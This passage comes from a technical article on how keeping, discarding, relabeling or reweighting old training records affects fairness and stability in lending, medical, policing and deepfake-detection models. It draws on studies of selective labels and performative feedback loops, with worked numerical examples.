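If only the label in a record is wrong, correcting it may allow the record to be kept. This can work for kidney function if the record includes the original creatinine result. *Enhancing End Stage Renal Disease Outcome Prediction* (2024) applied the 2021 equation to its existing data, and warned that doing so could change which patients belonged in the dataset. *Machine learning for dynamically predicting the onset of renal replacement therapy* (2022) used insurance claims without laboratory results, so its researchers had no creatinine values to use for recalculation.

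The US transplant system has tried a similar correction nationwide, for patients rather than training data. Patients can start earning waiting time when their eGFR falls to 20, and the old equation delayed that start for some Black patients. In January 2023, the system told hospitals to search old records and credit the lost time. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *An effort to remedy harm from a race-based kidney test* (2026), more than 21,000 Black candidates, fewer than one in three, gained a median of 1.7 years. Some of the others had probably not been diagnosed until their kidneys failed. The study's lead researcher also suggested that some hospitals had more resources than others for finding old tests.

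Obayemi and colleagues studied a Chicago transplant centre where 274 Black patients were candidates for the waiting-time correction. The centre corrected the waiting times of 109 and found no qualifying laboratory results for 104. The other 61 had died, left the list or already received a transplant. Test results were often scattered among emergency departments, family doctors and independent laboratories.

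A team that relabels training data would face the same problem. It could correct the records of patients with well-documented care, but would have to drop the others or keep their doubtful labels, and either choice could create a new bias. In Chicago, the patients who missed out didn't differ significantly in insurance, education or neighbourhood deprivation from those who gained time, but the study had 274 patients and could have missed modest differences.

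Giving old records less weight is easier, but it only reduces the influence of the wrong labels without correcting them. If the hospital with nine-tenths of its labels from the old equation cut the weight of those labels to a quarter, they would still carry 69% of the total weight. The average prediction would be about 12.2% for Black patients and 11.1% for others, still far from 15% and 9%. Giving Black patients more weight wouldn't correct their labels either.

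Many discriminatory labels cannot be corrected by recalculating a formula. A "rejected" label in a hiring file records only a manager's decision, and, as with a refused borrower, nobody knows how the applicant would have done. Using only the later performance of people who were hired leaves out everyone who was rejected. *Differential attainment in specialty training recruitment in the UK* describes this problem in the selection of public-health trainees, and suggests that the process treats some candidates unfairly. Selected candidates do well in later training, which seems to support the process, but their results don't show how the rejected candidates would have done.

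### When recent labels have the same bias

Dropping old records helps only if the newer labels are better. In *Data vs. Model Machine Learning Fairness Testing*, Shome, Cruz and van Deursen (2024) varied the training sample and found that group differences in a model's predictions generally rose and fell with those in the training labels. They suggest checking the labels before training. If a hospital checked its labels year by year, a switch to the race-free equation would appear as a jump in the ratio between the groups. Discrimination at a constant rate would produce no jump, and training only on recent records would preserve it.

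Changing an official rule may also leave people's decisions unchanged. Stanford Health Policy's *Removing Race Adjustment in Chronic Kidney Disease Care* reports that two years after Stanford's health system adopted the race-free equation, referrals of Black patients to kidney specialists had not changed. A model trained to predict kidney disease there would get labels based on the new equation from the date of the switch. But a model trained to predict referrals would learn much the same pattern from records before and after the switch, so dropping the older records would shrink the sample without removing any bias in who gets referred.

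## How can discarding old data harm a group?

If a lender discards its older loan records, every group loses about the same share of its data, but the loss does the most harm to groups that already had few records. A large group may still have thousands of recent examples, while a small one may have so few that much of what the model learns about it is due to chance. The model's predictions for the small group's members may then change from one update to the next for no good reason.

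### One window for two groups

Suppose group A supplies 2,500 loans a month and group B supplies 100. The lender estimates each group's default rate separately, and both rates drift by up to 0.1 percentage points a month. With $\sigma = 0.5$ as before, the window formula gives a best window of 2.9 months for A and 8.5 months for B. If the lender uses A's window for both groups, the bound on B's error is 3.2 percentage points, compared with 2.6 under B's own window.

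| Window | Bound for A (points) | Bound for B (points) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.10 | 5.10 | 4.00 |
| 3 months | 0.88 | 3.19 | 2.31 |
| 6 months | 1.01 | 2.64 | 1.63 |
| 12 months | 1.49 | 2.64 | 1.15 |
| 24 months | 2.60 | 3.42 | 0.82 |

The gap between the two groups' bounds shrinks as the window grows, because drift adds the same amount to both bounds and only the noise differs. The gap is smallest at 24 months, but both groups are worse off than at 12 months. A lender that chose its window by minimising the gap would therefore keep too much old data.

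A small group may not need a longer window if it changes faster. If B's default rate drifts by 0.5 points a month, five times as fast as A's, its best window is also 2.9 months. In general, the two best windows are equal when the ratio of the smaller group's drift to the larger group's is the square root of the ratio of their sizes, which here is $\sqrt{25} = 5$. If B drifts faster still, it needs a shorter window than A. At 0.5 points a month, B's error bound is 4.4 points even with its best window, because its records are scarce and go out of date quickly.

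The lender would also struggle to tell which case applies. A monthly average of 100 loans has a standard error of 5 points, so if the true drift were a steady 0.5 points a month, the lender would need about 17 months of data before its estimate of the drift was twice the estimate's standard error. By then, most of the loans needed to detect the drift would be too old to use.

### When group membership is an input

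Most models don't estimate each group separately, and how much a smaller training set harms a small group depends partly on whether the model uses group membership. In *A decomposition of Fisher's information to inform sample size*, Riley, Collins and colleagues (2025) show how to calculate how uncertain each person's predicted risk will be for a training set of a given size. They applied the method to a model of acute kidney injury, using records of 20,413 intensive-care patients, including 14,774 White and 508 Asian patients.

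If the model included ethnicity and were trained on only 795 records, about 20 of them from Asian patients, the 95% uncertainty interval around an Asian patient's risk would be 35 percentage points wide on average, compared with 13 for a White patient. The average for all patients, 17 points, hides this difference because 72% of them were White. If doctors acted on risks above 10%, predictions for Asian patients would have a 19% chance, on average, of being on the wrong side of that threshold, compared with 10% for White patients. With all 20,413 records, the problem largely disappears.

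Leaving ethnicity out of the model made the intervals equally wide for the two groups, at 17 points with 511 records. But a model that ignores group membership also fits one pattern to everybody, which caused the larger error for group B in the job-length example. These are theoretical calculations based on an assumed model, and they cover only the uncertainty from a limited sample.

### Four ways to update a diabetes model

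Bilionis and colleagues ran one of the few direct comparisons of keeping and discarding old data that also measures fairness. Their four datasets contain about 11,300 weekly records from 496 people under 20 with type 1 diabetes. They used logistic regression to predict high-risk weeks, defined as weeks with more than three episodes in which blood glucose stayed above 250 mg/dL for at least three hours.

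The researchers divided each dataset into six batches by the date of each patient's first record, and kept all of a patient's weeks in the same batch. They compared a frozen model with models retrained on the latest batch, on the full history, or on a random subset of the history. They tested the models on the next batch and, separately, on a fixed tenth of the patients.

The table gives averages over the four datasets. Where a row covers all four comparisons, it shows the range.

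| Measure | Frozen | Last batch | Random subset | Cumulative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.59–0.62 | 0.60–0.61 | 0.64–0.65 | 0.64–0.65 |
| AUC gap | 0.07–0.11 | 0.07–0.10 | 0.07–0.09 | 0.08–0.10 |
| Equal-opportunity gap, by sex | 0.21 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| by age | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| by caregiver's education | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| by caregiver's income | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
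| Demographic-parity gap, by sex | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| by age | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| by caregiver's education | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.18 |
| by caregiver's income | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.18 |
| Arbitrariness | 0.10–0.11 | 0.11 | 0.09–0.10 | 0.07–0.08 |

Bilionis and colleagues write that last-batch retraining consistently widened both the equal-opportunity gap and the demographic-parity gap. Their table supports this for age and education. For income, last-batch retraining gave an only slightly wider equal-opportunity gap than cumulative retraining and the same demographic-parity gap. For sex, it gave the narrowest gaps of all four strategies.

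The samples are also too small to settle the question. Each dataset had between 99 and 181 patients, so a test involved only about 10 to 30 of them on average. If each group contributed the equivalent of 12 independent high-risk weeks to a test, and the model caught 60% of those weeks in both groups, chance alone would produce an average gap of about 0.16. This is because the gap is measured as an absolute difference, so errors in opposite directions don't cancel out. Most of the equal-opportunity gaps in the table are close to that size. All the strategies were tested on the same patients, so comparisons between them are more informative than the gaps themselves, but a difference of 0.02 or 0.03 could easily be noise.

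The difference in AUC is clearer. The random subset was no larger than a typical batch, yet it matched the full history and beat the last batch by about 0.04, so the variety of the data seems to have mattered more than the amount. The subset covered both a longer period and more people, since the same number of weeks could come from up to five times as many patients, and the study can't separate these two effects. A lender whose records all come from different borrowers would gain only from the longer period, so a random subset would probably help it less.

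### Predictions that depend on chance

The random subset matched the full history on AUC but not on arbitrariness, the last row of the table. A prediction is *arbitrary* to the extent that it depends on which records happened to be in the training set. Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, measure this by drawing many random samples from the same training data, training a model on each, and comparing the models' predictions for one person. If $B_1$ of the $B$ models predict yes and $B_0$ predict no, the person's *self-consistency* is the chance that two of the models agree:

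$$1 - \frac{2B_0B_1}{B(B-1)}.$$

With 100 models, a unanimous prediction has a self-consistency of 1, a 90–10 split gives 0.82, and an even split gives just under 0.5. For someone with an even split, the decision is effectively a coin toss. With random forests trained on COMPAS, a dataset used to predict reoffending, nearly a quarter of people had roughly even splits.

Discarding old records makes this worse and also makes predictions less steady over time. The next table shows how much the lender's estimate of each group's default rate would typically change by chance from one monthly update to the next if the true rate stayed the same.

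| Training set | Group A (points) | Group B (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Latest month | 1.41 | 7.07 |
| Latest 12 months | 0.12 | 0.59 |
| Full history after two years | 0.04 | 0.20 |

Consecutive models share no records under last-batch retraining, while consecutive twelve-month windows share eleven months of data. Group B's estimate moves five times as much as group A's in every row. With a full history, the movement is too small to matter for most borrowers, but with a single month of data, a member of group B could be approved in March and refused in April with the same application. A change in the prediction for the same case is called a *flip*.

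A low flip rate isn't a sufficient goal. A model that is never retrained never flips a prediction, but its predictions can still be arbitrary because they depend on which data happened to be in the first batch. Some predictions should also flip when borrowers' circumstances change.

Overall accuracy is a poor guide to how many predictions flip when a model is retrained. *Be Intentional About Fairness!* (2025) shows that switching a person's prediction from the likelier outcome to the other reduces the expected number of correct predictions by $|2p-1|$, where $p$ is the person's probability of a positive outcome. The reduction is 0.04 for a borrower with a 52% chance of repaying and 0.90 for one with a 95% chance. Two models can therefore disagree about many people near a 50% cut-off and still be almost equally accurate. A group with more members near the cut-off will have more flips, even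 if it has plenty of data.

That may explain why predictions aren't always more arbitrary for the smaller group. Cooper and colleagues found almost no difference in arbitrariness by race in the COMPAS data. In Old Adult, a dataset drawn from the US census, predictions were more arbitrary for men, who are the majority.

Some prediction tasks are also much more stable than others. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) compared 78 scoring rules with nearly the same accuracy and found that they all agreed on almost 70% of cases.

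In the diabetes study, 0% to 7% of predictions flipped from one model to the next. Bilionis and colleagues also counted the patients whose predictions flipped in more than a fifth of the updates and those whose self-consistency fell below 0.75 at any point.

| Groups | Frequent flips | Low self-consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Older and younger patients | 4.2% and 1.3% | 11.5% and 9.7% |
| Female and male | 5.2% and 4.2% | 12.9% and 9.7% |
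| Lower and higher income | 5.4% and 3.6% | 16.9% and 13.2% |
| Lower and higher education | 5.1% and 4.4% | 9.1% and 8.9% |

The study concludes that instability falls disproportionately on vulnerable patients. All eight comparisons support this if older children count as vulnerable, but if the 496 patients were split evenly into two groups, a difference of one percentage point would be only two or three patients. The study also doesn't break these figures down by retraining strategy, so they don't show how much of the instability came from discarding data.

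### When the new records contain an extra input

A team may drop old records because those records lack an input that newer ones have. Siddappa, Raju and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets Re-ranked When a Clinical Model Gains New Data?*, studied what happens to people who are missing the new input. Three hours after emergency patients arrived, they predicted which ones the hospital would admit. Only some patients had laboratory results by then. One updated model used those results, and another was retrained on only the old inputs.

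Each model flagged the 20% of visits with the highest predicted risk. Among patients who had no laboratory results and were later admitted, the model retrained on the old inputs flagged 18.8%, while the model that used laboratory data flagged 4.2%. At a second hospital, the figures were 22.6% and 4.9%. The model that used laboratory data still caught more admitted patients overall, so a team that checked only the total would have missed the worse result for patients without laboratory results.

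Both updates used the same training visits, so this isn't direct evidence about dropping records. But if a lender started using bank-account data and dropped all the loans made without it, the lender would have even fewer examples of applicants who couldn't supply that data. If the lender kept the old loans, it would still need to check how the new model ranked those applicants.

### When a group becomes rarer in recent data

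So far, each group's share of the records has stayed the same. If a group becomes less common in the recent data, a short window can also shift the model towards everyone else's pattern. In the job-length example, the correct slopes today are 2 for group A and 0 for group B. A line fitted to records that follow these patterns has a slope of $2(1-s)$, where $s$ is B's share of the records. Suppose both patterns have held throughout the history, and B supplies 25% of all the records but only 5% of the recent ones.

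| Training set | Fitted slope | Error for A | Error for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 1.50 | 0.50 | 1.50 |
| Recent window | 1.90 | 0.10 | 1.90 |

Collecting a larger number of recent records with the same mix of applicants wouldn't help group B, because the small sample isn't the cause of this error. A model trained only on the recent window also does better for the average recent applicant, so it would score higher in a test on recent data.

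Catastrophic forgetting can cause a similar shift when a team continues training an existing neural network on new data alone. Each training step reduces the error on the current batch, even if that makes predictions worse for people missing from it. Some groups can lose more accuracy than others, because the parameters their predictions depend on may change more.

### Unequal forgetting in deepfake detection

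In *Time to Fake It*, Das, Böse and colleagues (2026) tested this on detectors of deepfakes, images that AI has generated or altered. They trained a detector on 11 datasets, each containing fakes made in a different way, in the order of their release between 2019 and 2023. At each step, one version trained on all the data so far, and another continued training on only the newest dataset.

After the last update, they tested both versions on the first dataset again. They measured equal opportunity as the average distance between each group's true-positive rate (here, the share of fakes that the detector catches) and the overall rate.

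| Groups | Before any update | All data so far | Newest data only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.000 | 0.001 | 0.089 |
| Age | 0.002 | 0.001 | 0.044 |
| Skin tone | 0.002 | 0.003 | 0.206 |
| Gender and skin tone combined | 0.003 | 0.003 | 0.163 |

When the detector was updated using only the newest data, its detection rates for different skin tones came to differ from the overall rate by an average of 21 percentage points. It had started with almost no disparity, so the gap arose during the updates. Six methods designed to limit forgetting reduced the gap only to between 6.4 and 17.3 points. Some of them preserved most of the detector's accuracy, which shows that limiting forgetting on average doesn't ensure that detection stays equally reliable across groups.

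Having few examples of a group explained only part of the pattern. One method keeps the parameters that mattered most for earlier data from changing much. It protected the parameters used for women with dark skin (about 12% of the training data) better than those used for women with medium skin tones (about 34%). Another method stores a small set of learned adjustments for each dataset and picks the set that seems to fit a new image. It picked the wrong set more often for people with dark skin than for people with light skin, although the training data contained more people with dark skin.

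These disparities matter only if people still use the older kinds of fake. That is plausible, since anyone trying to evade a detector can go back to an old tool. A lender whose old loan products no longer exist would have less reason to worry if its model became worse at predicting repayment on them.

### A smaller gap can mean a worse model

Forgetting can also narrow the gap between groups by making a model perform badly for everyone. Ceccon, Fabris and colleagues (2024), in *Fairness Evolution in Continual Learning for Medical Imaging*, trained models to recognise diseases in chest X-rays, introducing a few new diseases at each of five steps. They compared a model trained on all the diseases at once with one that continued training on only the newest step's data. The age gap below is the true-positive rate for patients under 20 minus the rate for those over 60.

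| Dataset and training | AUC | Age gap |
|---|---|---|
| CheXpert, all data | 0.78 | 0.148 |
| CheXpert, newest step only | 0.55 | 0.014 |
| ChestX-ray14, all data | 0.78 | −0.024 |
| ChestX-ray14, newest step only | 0.57 | −0.115 |

In the CheXpert data, the gap almost vanished, but the model also lost almost all of its ability to recognise the earlier diseases. In ChestX-ray14, similar forgetting widened the gap, to the disadvantage of younger patients. Ceccon and colleagues therefore compare fairness only among models that still perform reasonably well.

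Two such models used no stored images from earlier steps. The researchers used the previous model to fill in the missing information about the old diseases in each new image. One new model learned to match the previous model's probabilities, and the other used the previous model's yes-or-no answers as labels. On CheXpert, the two had nearly the same AUC, at 0.68 and 0.69, but their gaps in true-positive rate between men and women were 0.028 and 0.001. The results have no error margins, so the difference in gaps may not reflect a real difference between the methods.

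Forgetting can sometimes reduce a model's bias. *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Learning through Model Growth* (2025) reports that when researchers fine-tuned a language model on a series of new tasks, its measured social bias fell in every category, most of all for religion, sexual orientation and a mixed "others" category. A second model, built by a different method, showed no such overall improvement. The first model's reading comprehension also declined, so its lower bias score may partly reflect a poorer understanding of the test questions.

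## What changes when a model's decisions shape the new data?

Many deployed models influence the new records they are retrained on, though most comparisons so far have assumed that they don't. A lender's approvals determine whose outcomes it can train on, a problem known as *selective labels*. Predictions can also change the outcomes they predict, in which case they are called *performative*. For example, if a lender charges a borrower more because of a poor score, the higher payments may cause a default. Both effects create a *feedback loop*, in which a model's outputs influence the training data of its successors, so the newest records are not necessarily the most reliable.

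### A group that stops getting loans

Suppose 20 self-employed members of group B apply for loans every month. Their true chance of repaying is 85%, and the lender approves anyone whose predicted chance is at least 80%. But in the launch data, only 14 of 20 such borrowers repaid. The lender then retrains the model three times.

| | Cumulative retraining | Last-batch retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Launch | 20 records; predicts 70%; refuses | 20 records; predicts 70%; refuses |
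| First retraining | Same 20 records; predicts 70%; refuses | No records; predicts 78%; refuses |
| Second retraining | Same 20 records; predicts 70%; refuses | No records; predicts 82%; approves |
| Third retraining | Same 20 records; predicts 70%; refuses | 20 new records, 17 repaid; predicts 85%; approves |

Under cumulative retraining, the lender learns nothing about these applicants beyond the unlucky first sample. Last-batch retraining discards that sample, so the model's estimate for the group comes from borrowers with similar files and changes with every batch. Here the estimate happened to cross the cut-off. If it had stayed at 78%, the lender would have kept refusing the group with no record of how its members repay.

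Mistakes against a group can last because the loop corrects only those in its favour. If 19 of the first 20 borrowers had repaid, the lender would have approved the group, collected more outcomes and corrected its estimate. Small groups are more exposed to lasting mistakes because, with a true repayment rate of 85%, the observed rate will fall below 80% about 17% of the time for 20 loans, compared with about 2% for 200.

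Lenders have long tried to fill the gap by inferring how refused applicants would have repaid, which they call *reject inference*. Kozodoi, Lessmann and Alamgir (2024) found in *Fighting Sampling Bias* that this improves credit scores only modestly. Correcting how lenders evaluate their models was more promising, and using the corrected evaluation to decide how many applicants to accept raised profit by about 8%.

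### Why the usual fairness checks miss the problem

A lender that measures equal opportunity only on the people it has just approved will always find a gap of zero, because everyone in that sample got a loan. It could instead test a new model on loans that earlier models or loan officers approved, but this can also mislead. In the next example, officers used to approve most of group A's good applicants but only half of group B's. The lender sets a cut-off for each group so that the new model approves 80% of the good borrowers on record.

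| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants who would repay | 800 | 600 |
| Approved in the past | 700 | 300 |
| New model approves, among those | 560 (80%) | 240 (80%) |
| New model approves, among the others | 20 of 100 | 60 of 300 |
| True-positive rate among all applicants | 72.5% | 50% |

In *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data*, Kallus and Zhou (2018) call the unfairness that remains after such an adjustment *residual unfairness*. They prove that, under certain conditions, it harms the same group that earlier decisions disadvantaged. This happens because officers gave group A's borderline applicants more benefit of the doubt. Group B's applicants needed stronger files to get a loan and enter the records, so a cut-off that suits the group's recorded borrowers is too strict for its other members.

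Kallus and Zhou also studied New York's stop-and-frisk records. They trained a model to predict whether a search would find a weapon, and adjusted it so that, among people police had stopped, it would wrongly target 11% of innocent people in every racial group. They then reweighted the records to match the city's population by race and precinct. The estimated error rate was still 11% for non-Hispanic white people, but 14% for Black people, 15% for Black Hispanic people and 20% for white Hispanic people. These estimates assume that the people police stopped resembled people of the same race in the same precinct who weren't stopped.

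Reweighting gives more influence to the kinds of people who rarely enter the records. A lender can reweight if it has kept the applications it refused, even though they have no outcomes. A rule that deletes refused applications therefore also removes a way of checking the model. Reweighting fails for any kind of applicant the lender has never approved, because there are no outcomes to reweight.

Older records can help here. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) calculates the weights from the chance that *any* past policy would have accepted a person. Suppose the current policy approves a certain kind of applicant 10% of the time, and two earlier policies each approved them 50% of the time. Ignoring a constant for each group, the weight under the current policy alone is $0.9/0.1 = 9$, so a few loans would dominate the estimate. Pooling all three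 policies reduces the weight to $0.9/(1 - 0.5 \times 0.5 \times 0.9) \approx 1.2$. Pooling is valid only if people with the same file still repay at the same rate as before.

Their method, SELLF, combines these weights with a second model that predicts the missing outcomes. SELLF penalises the lending policy when the estimated group gap is large and when the people it accepts differ too sharply from those it refuses. The second penalty pushes the lender to accept some applicants whose outcomes are uncertain and learn from them.

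In simulated lending, an algorithm that ignored fairness left a true equal-opportunity gap of 0.38. Algorithms that controlled the gap only among accepted people did no better overall, with true gaps of 0.30 to 0.41, while SELLF reduced the gap to 0.03. The lender's funds, which started at 1,000, averaged 1,246 under SELLF and 1,625 under the algorithm that ignored fairness. In simulated school admissions, SELLF missed the target gap of 0.05, reaching 0.12 compared with 0.15 without any fairness control.

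### Why dropping old police records doesn't break the loop

Predictive policing is one of the earliest well-studied cases of selective data. Software forecasts where crime will occur, police patrol there, and the crimes they find become training data. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models this with an urn of red and black balls, one colour for each of two neighbourhoods. Each day, the only officer goes to the neighbourhood that matches the colour of a randomly drawn ball. If the officer finds a crime there, another ball of that colour goes into the urn.

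If both neighbourhoods have the same crime rate, the long-run share of red balls is random, with a distribution that depends only on the starting numbers. Starting with 609 red balls and 379 black ones, the system would probably end up sending the officer to the red neighbourhood between 59% and 65% of the time, and further data would never correct this to an even split. If the crime rates are 10% and 11%, the system ends up sending the officer only to the neighbourhood with the 11% rate.

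The simulation started with 609 and 379 incidents, the counts for two areas of Oakland, California. Based on estimates of drug use there, the first area should have received 56.7% of patrols, but its share in the simulation rose to 100%. Adding crimes that residents reported reduced the error but did not eliminate it.

Ensign and colleagues tested forgetting by giving each ball a 1% chance of disappearing each day, and got similar results with and without it. They also simulated PredPol, a commercial system, training it on only the previous 180 days of incidents, and its forecasts still failed to settle at the right rates. Recent records are distorted in the same way as older ones because police collected them by following the forecasts. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) cites an investigation that found PredPol disproportionately targeted Black and Latino neighbourhoods.

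Discarding records did help when the share discarded depended on how much time police had spent in each neighbourhood. Suppose both neighbourhoods have a 10% crime rate and the officer spends 90 of 100 days in the first. The officer will find about nine crimes there and one in the second. Randomly dropping 90% of the first neighbourhood's records and 10% of the second's leaves an expected 0.9 in each. With this correction, the simulated patrols moved towards the correct shares. The correction assumes that officers find crime at its true rate wherever they go, which may not hold in real policing.

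### When outcomes follow predictions

The second kind of loop can occur even when every outcome is observed. *Performative Prediction* (2020) gave a general theory of it. A model is *performatively stable* if retraining it on the data its own deployment produces gives back the same model. Repeatedly retraining on the latest data converges to a unique stable model when the data respond weakly enough to predictions and the loss function is sufficiently well behaved.

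Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, extends the theory to strong responses. In the simplest version, the average outcome for a person with inputs $x$ is $\alpha f^*(x) + \beta f_t(x)$. Here $f^*$ is a *stable signal* that doesn't depend on the model, $f_t$ is the deployed model's prediction, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the strengths of the signal and the feedback. Retraining on the latest data by least squares recovers this average, so

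$$f_{t+1} = \alpha f^* + \beta f_t.$$

Predictions stop changing at

$$f_\infty = \frac{\alpha f^*}{1-\beta},$$

and each round multiplies the distance from that point by $\beta$. Retraining therefore converges if $\beta$ lies between −1 and 1.

Suppose a lender predicts how many percentage points a borrower's default risk is above average. The borrower's own circumstances add 4 points, and for each point predicted, the lender charges a higher interest rate that adds another half point, so $\beta = 0.5$. If the lender starts by treating the borrower as average, its successive predictions are 0, 4, 6, 7 and 7.5, approaching 8. A prediction of 8 is accurate, because such borrowers then default at a rate 8 points above average, but the lender's pricing causes half of that extra risk.

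A test on recent data would show nothing wrong. *A Mathematical Model of the Hidden Feedback Loop Effect* (Veprikov, Afanasyev and Khritankov, 2024) showed, in simulations with a sliding window of data, that a model's measured error can shrink towards zero simply because outcomes closely follow its predictions.

If $\beta$ is 1 or more, predictions in the model grow without limit. *Regularisation*, a penalty on large predictions that teams normally use to avoid fitting noise, can prevent this. With a penalty $\delta f^2$, the update and its fixed point become

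$$f_{t+1} = \frac{\alpha f^* + \beta f_t}{1+\delta}, \qquad f_\delta = \frac{\alpha f^*}{1+\delta-\beta}.$$

With $\beta = 2$, setting $\delta = 4$ shrinks the distance to two-fifths of its previous size each round. The borrower's prediction then settles at 1.3 points. Regularisation preserves the ranking of borrowers when $\beta$ is the same for everyone, but it distorts the size of the predicted risks, so a lender that needs calibrated probabilities can't use the predictions directly.

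Hardt also shows how to recover the signal from three successive models. In the sequence 4, 6, 7, the second change is half the first, so $\beta = 0.5$, and the borrower's own contribution is $6 - 0.5 \times 4 = 4$ points. To make this calculation, a lender has to keep its old models or their predictions. The calculation works only if the signal and the feedback stayed constant.

### How keeping every batch changes the loop

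Now suppose the lender trains on every batch since launch, the batches are equally large, and their inputs have the same distribution. The following derivation is worked here from Hardt's update rule, not taken from the paper. Each new model averages the outcomes produced under all its predecessors:

$$f_{t+1} = \frac{1}{t+1}\sum_{k=0}^{t}\big(\alpha f^* + \beta f_k\big).$$

For $t \ge 1$, the terms up to $t-1$ add up to $t f_t$, because that is how the lender obtained $f_t$. Hence $(t+1)f_{t+1} = t f_t + \alpha f^* + \beta f_t$, which also holds at $t = 0$. Subtracting the fixed point gives

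$$f_{t+1} - f_\infty = \frac{t+\beta}{t+1}\,\big(f_t - f_\infty\big).$$

The stable point is the same as before, but the speed differs. The table gives the error after ten rounds as a percentage of its starting size.

| Feedback $\beta$ | Last-batch retraining | Cumulative retraining |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 18% |
| 0.9 | 35% | 74% |
| −0.5 | 0.1% | 0.9% |
| −1.5 | 5,767% | 0.2% |
| 1.5 | 5,767% | 370% |

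At $\beta = 0.5$, last-batch retraining brings the error below 1% in seven rounds, while cumulative retraining takes about 3,200, or more than 260 years of monthly updates. Hardt finds a similar slowdown when language models train on a growing pool of data that includes text generated by earlier models.

Feedback is negative when acting on a prediction makes it less likely to come true. If the lender offers payment holidays to borrowers it considers risky, they may default less often than predicted. The next model then underestimates their risk, the lender withdraws the help, and defaults rise again. When $\beta$ is below −1, these swings grow if the lender retrains on only the latest batch. Averaging over all past batches dampens them, and the predictions converge. The same algebra shows that the last two batches are enough for convergence when $\beta$ is between −2 and 1. If $\beta$ is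 above 1, old data slow the runaway growth but don't stop it.

*Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) proves for a more general setting that training on the last two batches can converge in cases where training on only the latest may not. The paper also simulates credit scoring with models trained on the last one, two or four batches, half the history, or all of it. Moving from one batch to two nearly halved the effect of each deployment on the model's loss in the early rounds, and longer windows brought progressively smaller further reductions.

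Their result seems to conflict with the slowdown at $\beta = 0.5$. The direction of the feedback probably explains the difference. In their simulation, applicants with a high predicted risk tended to change some of their details, which made those details less informative whenever the model relied on them. This resembles a negative $\beta$, where averaging helps.

The calculations from Hardt's model also assume unlimited data in every batch. With real batches, last-batch retraining would quickly get close to the stable point and then keep moving around it because of sampling noise, especially for small groups.

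### Equal risks, unequal feedback

Feedback may be stronger for some groups than for others. For instance, if members of group B have smaller savings, a higher interest rate will push more of them into default. Hardt's model allows $\beta$ to depend on the inputs, so each person's prediction settles at a level that depends on their own $\beta$.

Suppose a borrower from each group has circumstances that add 4 points of risk, and $\beta$ is 0.2 for group A and 0.6 for group B. The stable predictions are $4/0.8 = 5$ points for A and $4/0.4 = 10$ for B. Both are calibrated, but they differ only because the two groups respond differently to the lender's prices. Training on more recent data wouldn't remove this difference, because it is present in those data too.

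Cumulative retraining makes this difference appear more slowly. If both predictions start at zero, they reach about 4.8 and 7.4 points after ten rounds, a gap of 2.5 instead of 5. A team might conclude that the old data made the model fairer even though the gap is still growing. Regularisation with $\delta = 1$ lowers the stable predictions to 2.2 and 2.9 points, but it also shrinks differences in risk that feedback did not cause.

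### When both loops operate together

Hardt's results require outcomes to keep arriving for every kind of person. If a lender refuses an entire group, the latest batch contains no outcomes for that group, and the formula no longer describes what retraining does. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), who had earlier developed SELLF, prove in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* that retraining only on accepted applicants can end arbitrarily far from the stable solution, even if nobody responds to the predictions.

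Their proof uses a deliberately simple case. In lending terms, 10% of applicants are salaried and 90% are self-employed, and all of them would repay. The model has one parameter, $\theta$, which ranges from 0 to a limit $B$. It gives salaried applicants a score of $\theta$ and self-employed applicants a score of $-\theta$, and the lender approves scores of zero or more. If the lender could see everyone's outcomes, the best value would be $\theta = 0$, which approves everybody. But if the lender starts with any positive value, it approves only salaried applicants and sees only their outcomes. Because they all repay, retraining raises $\theta$ to $B$, however large that limit is. The example proves that a large error is possible but doesn't show how common it is, since most real models could give both groups a high score.

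One remedy is to replace each refused applicant's missing outcome with a range of possible repayment rates and train the model against the worst case in that range. Past loans can narrow the range. If past applicants at one point in the data repaid 85% of the time, and the rate can change by at most 15 percentage points per unit of distance, then refused applicants 0.4 units away must have a rate between 79% and 91%.

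In a simulation with 100,000 applicants per round, this narrowed the average range for refused applicants to 8 points after 400 rounds, and the method came closer to the stable solution than any of the practical alternatives. Khorsandi and colleagues' approach of pooling past batches did almost exactly as well as using only the latest accepted applicants. The old loans were useful as evidence about people the lender now refuses, but simply adding them to the training set did not improve the results.

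The method requires an estimate of how quickly repayment rates can change from one kind of applicant to the next. That estimate can't come from loans approved under a strict cut-off, because applicants on the other side of it received no loans. The main simulations also held the repayment rate for each kind of applicant constant over time, so old loan data never became misleading.

### When data from before deployment help

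Records from before the first model have a special value in Hardt's setting, because they contain the signal without the feedback. Suppose the lender always gives them a fixed share $\rho$ of the training weight and gives the rest to the latest batch. Under the same assumptions as the cumulative derivation, the update becomes

$$f_{t+1} = \alpha f^* + (1-\rho)\beta f_t.$$

Giving the old records weight $\rho$ reduces the feedback from $\beta$ to $(1-\rho)\beta$. If they get half the weight, even $\beta = 1.5$ leads to a stable model, because the effective feedback is 0.75. Cumulative retraining doesn't provide this protection, since the share of pre-deployment records shrinks as new batches arrive.

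Anchoring predictions to old records makes them less accurate. For the borrower whose circumstances add 4 points of risk, with $\beta = 0.5$ and half the weight on old records, the prediction settles at 5.3 points instead of 8. The borrower's actual extra risk is then 6.7 points, so the lender underestimates it by 1.3. A lender forecasting its losses would want the accurate figure, but one trying to avoid penalising borrowers for the effects of its own prices might accept the error.

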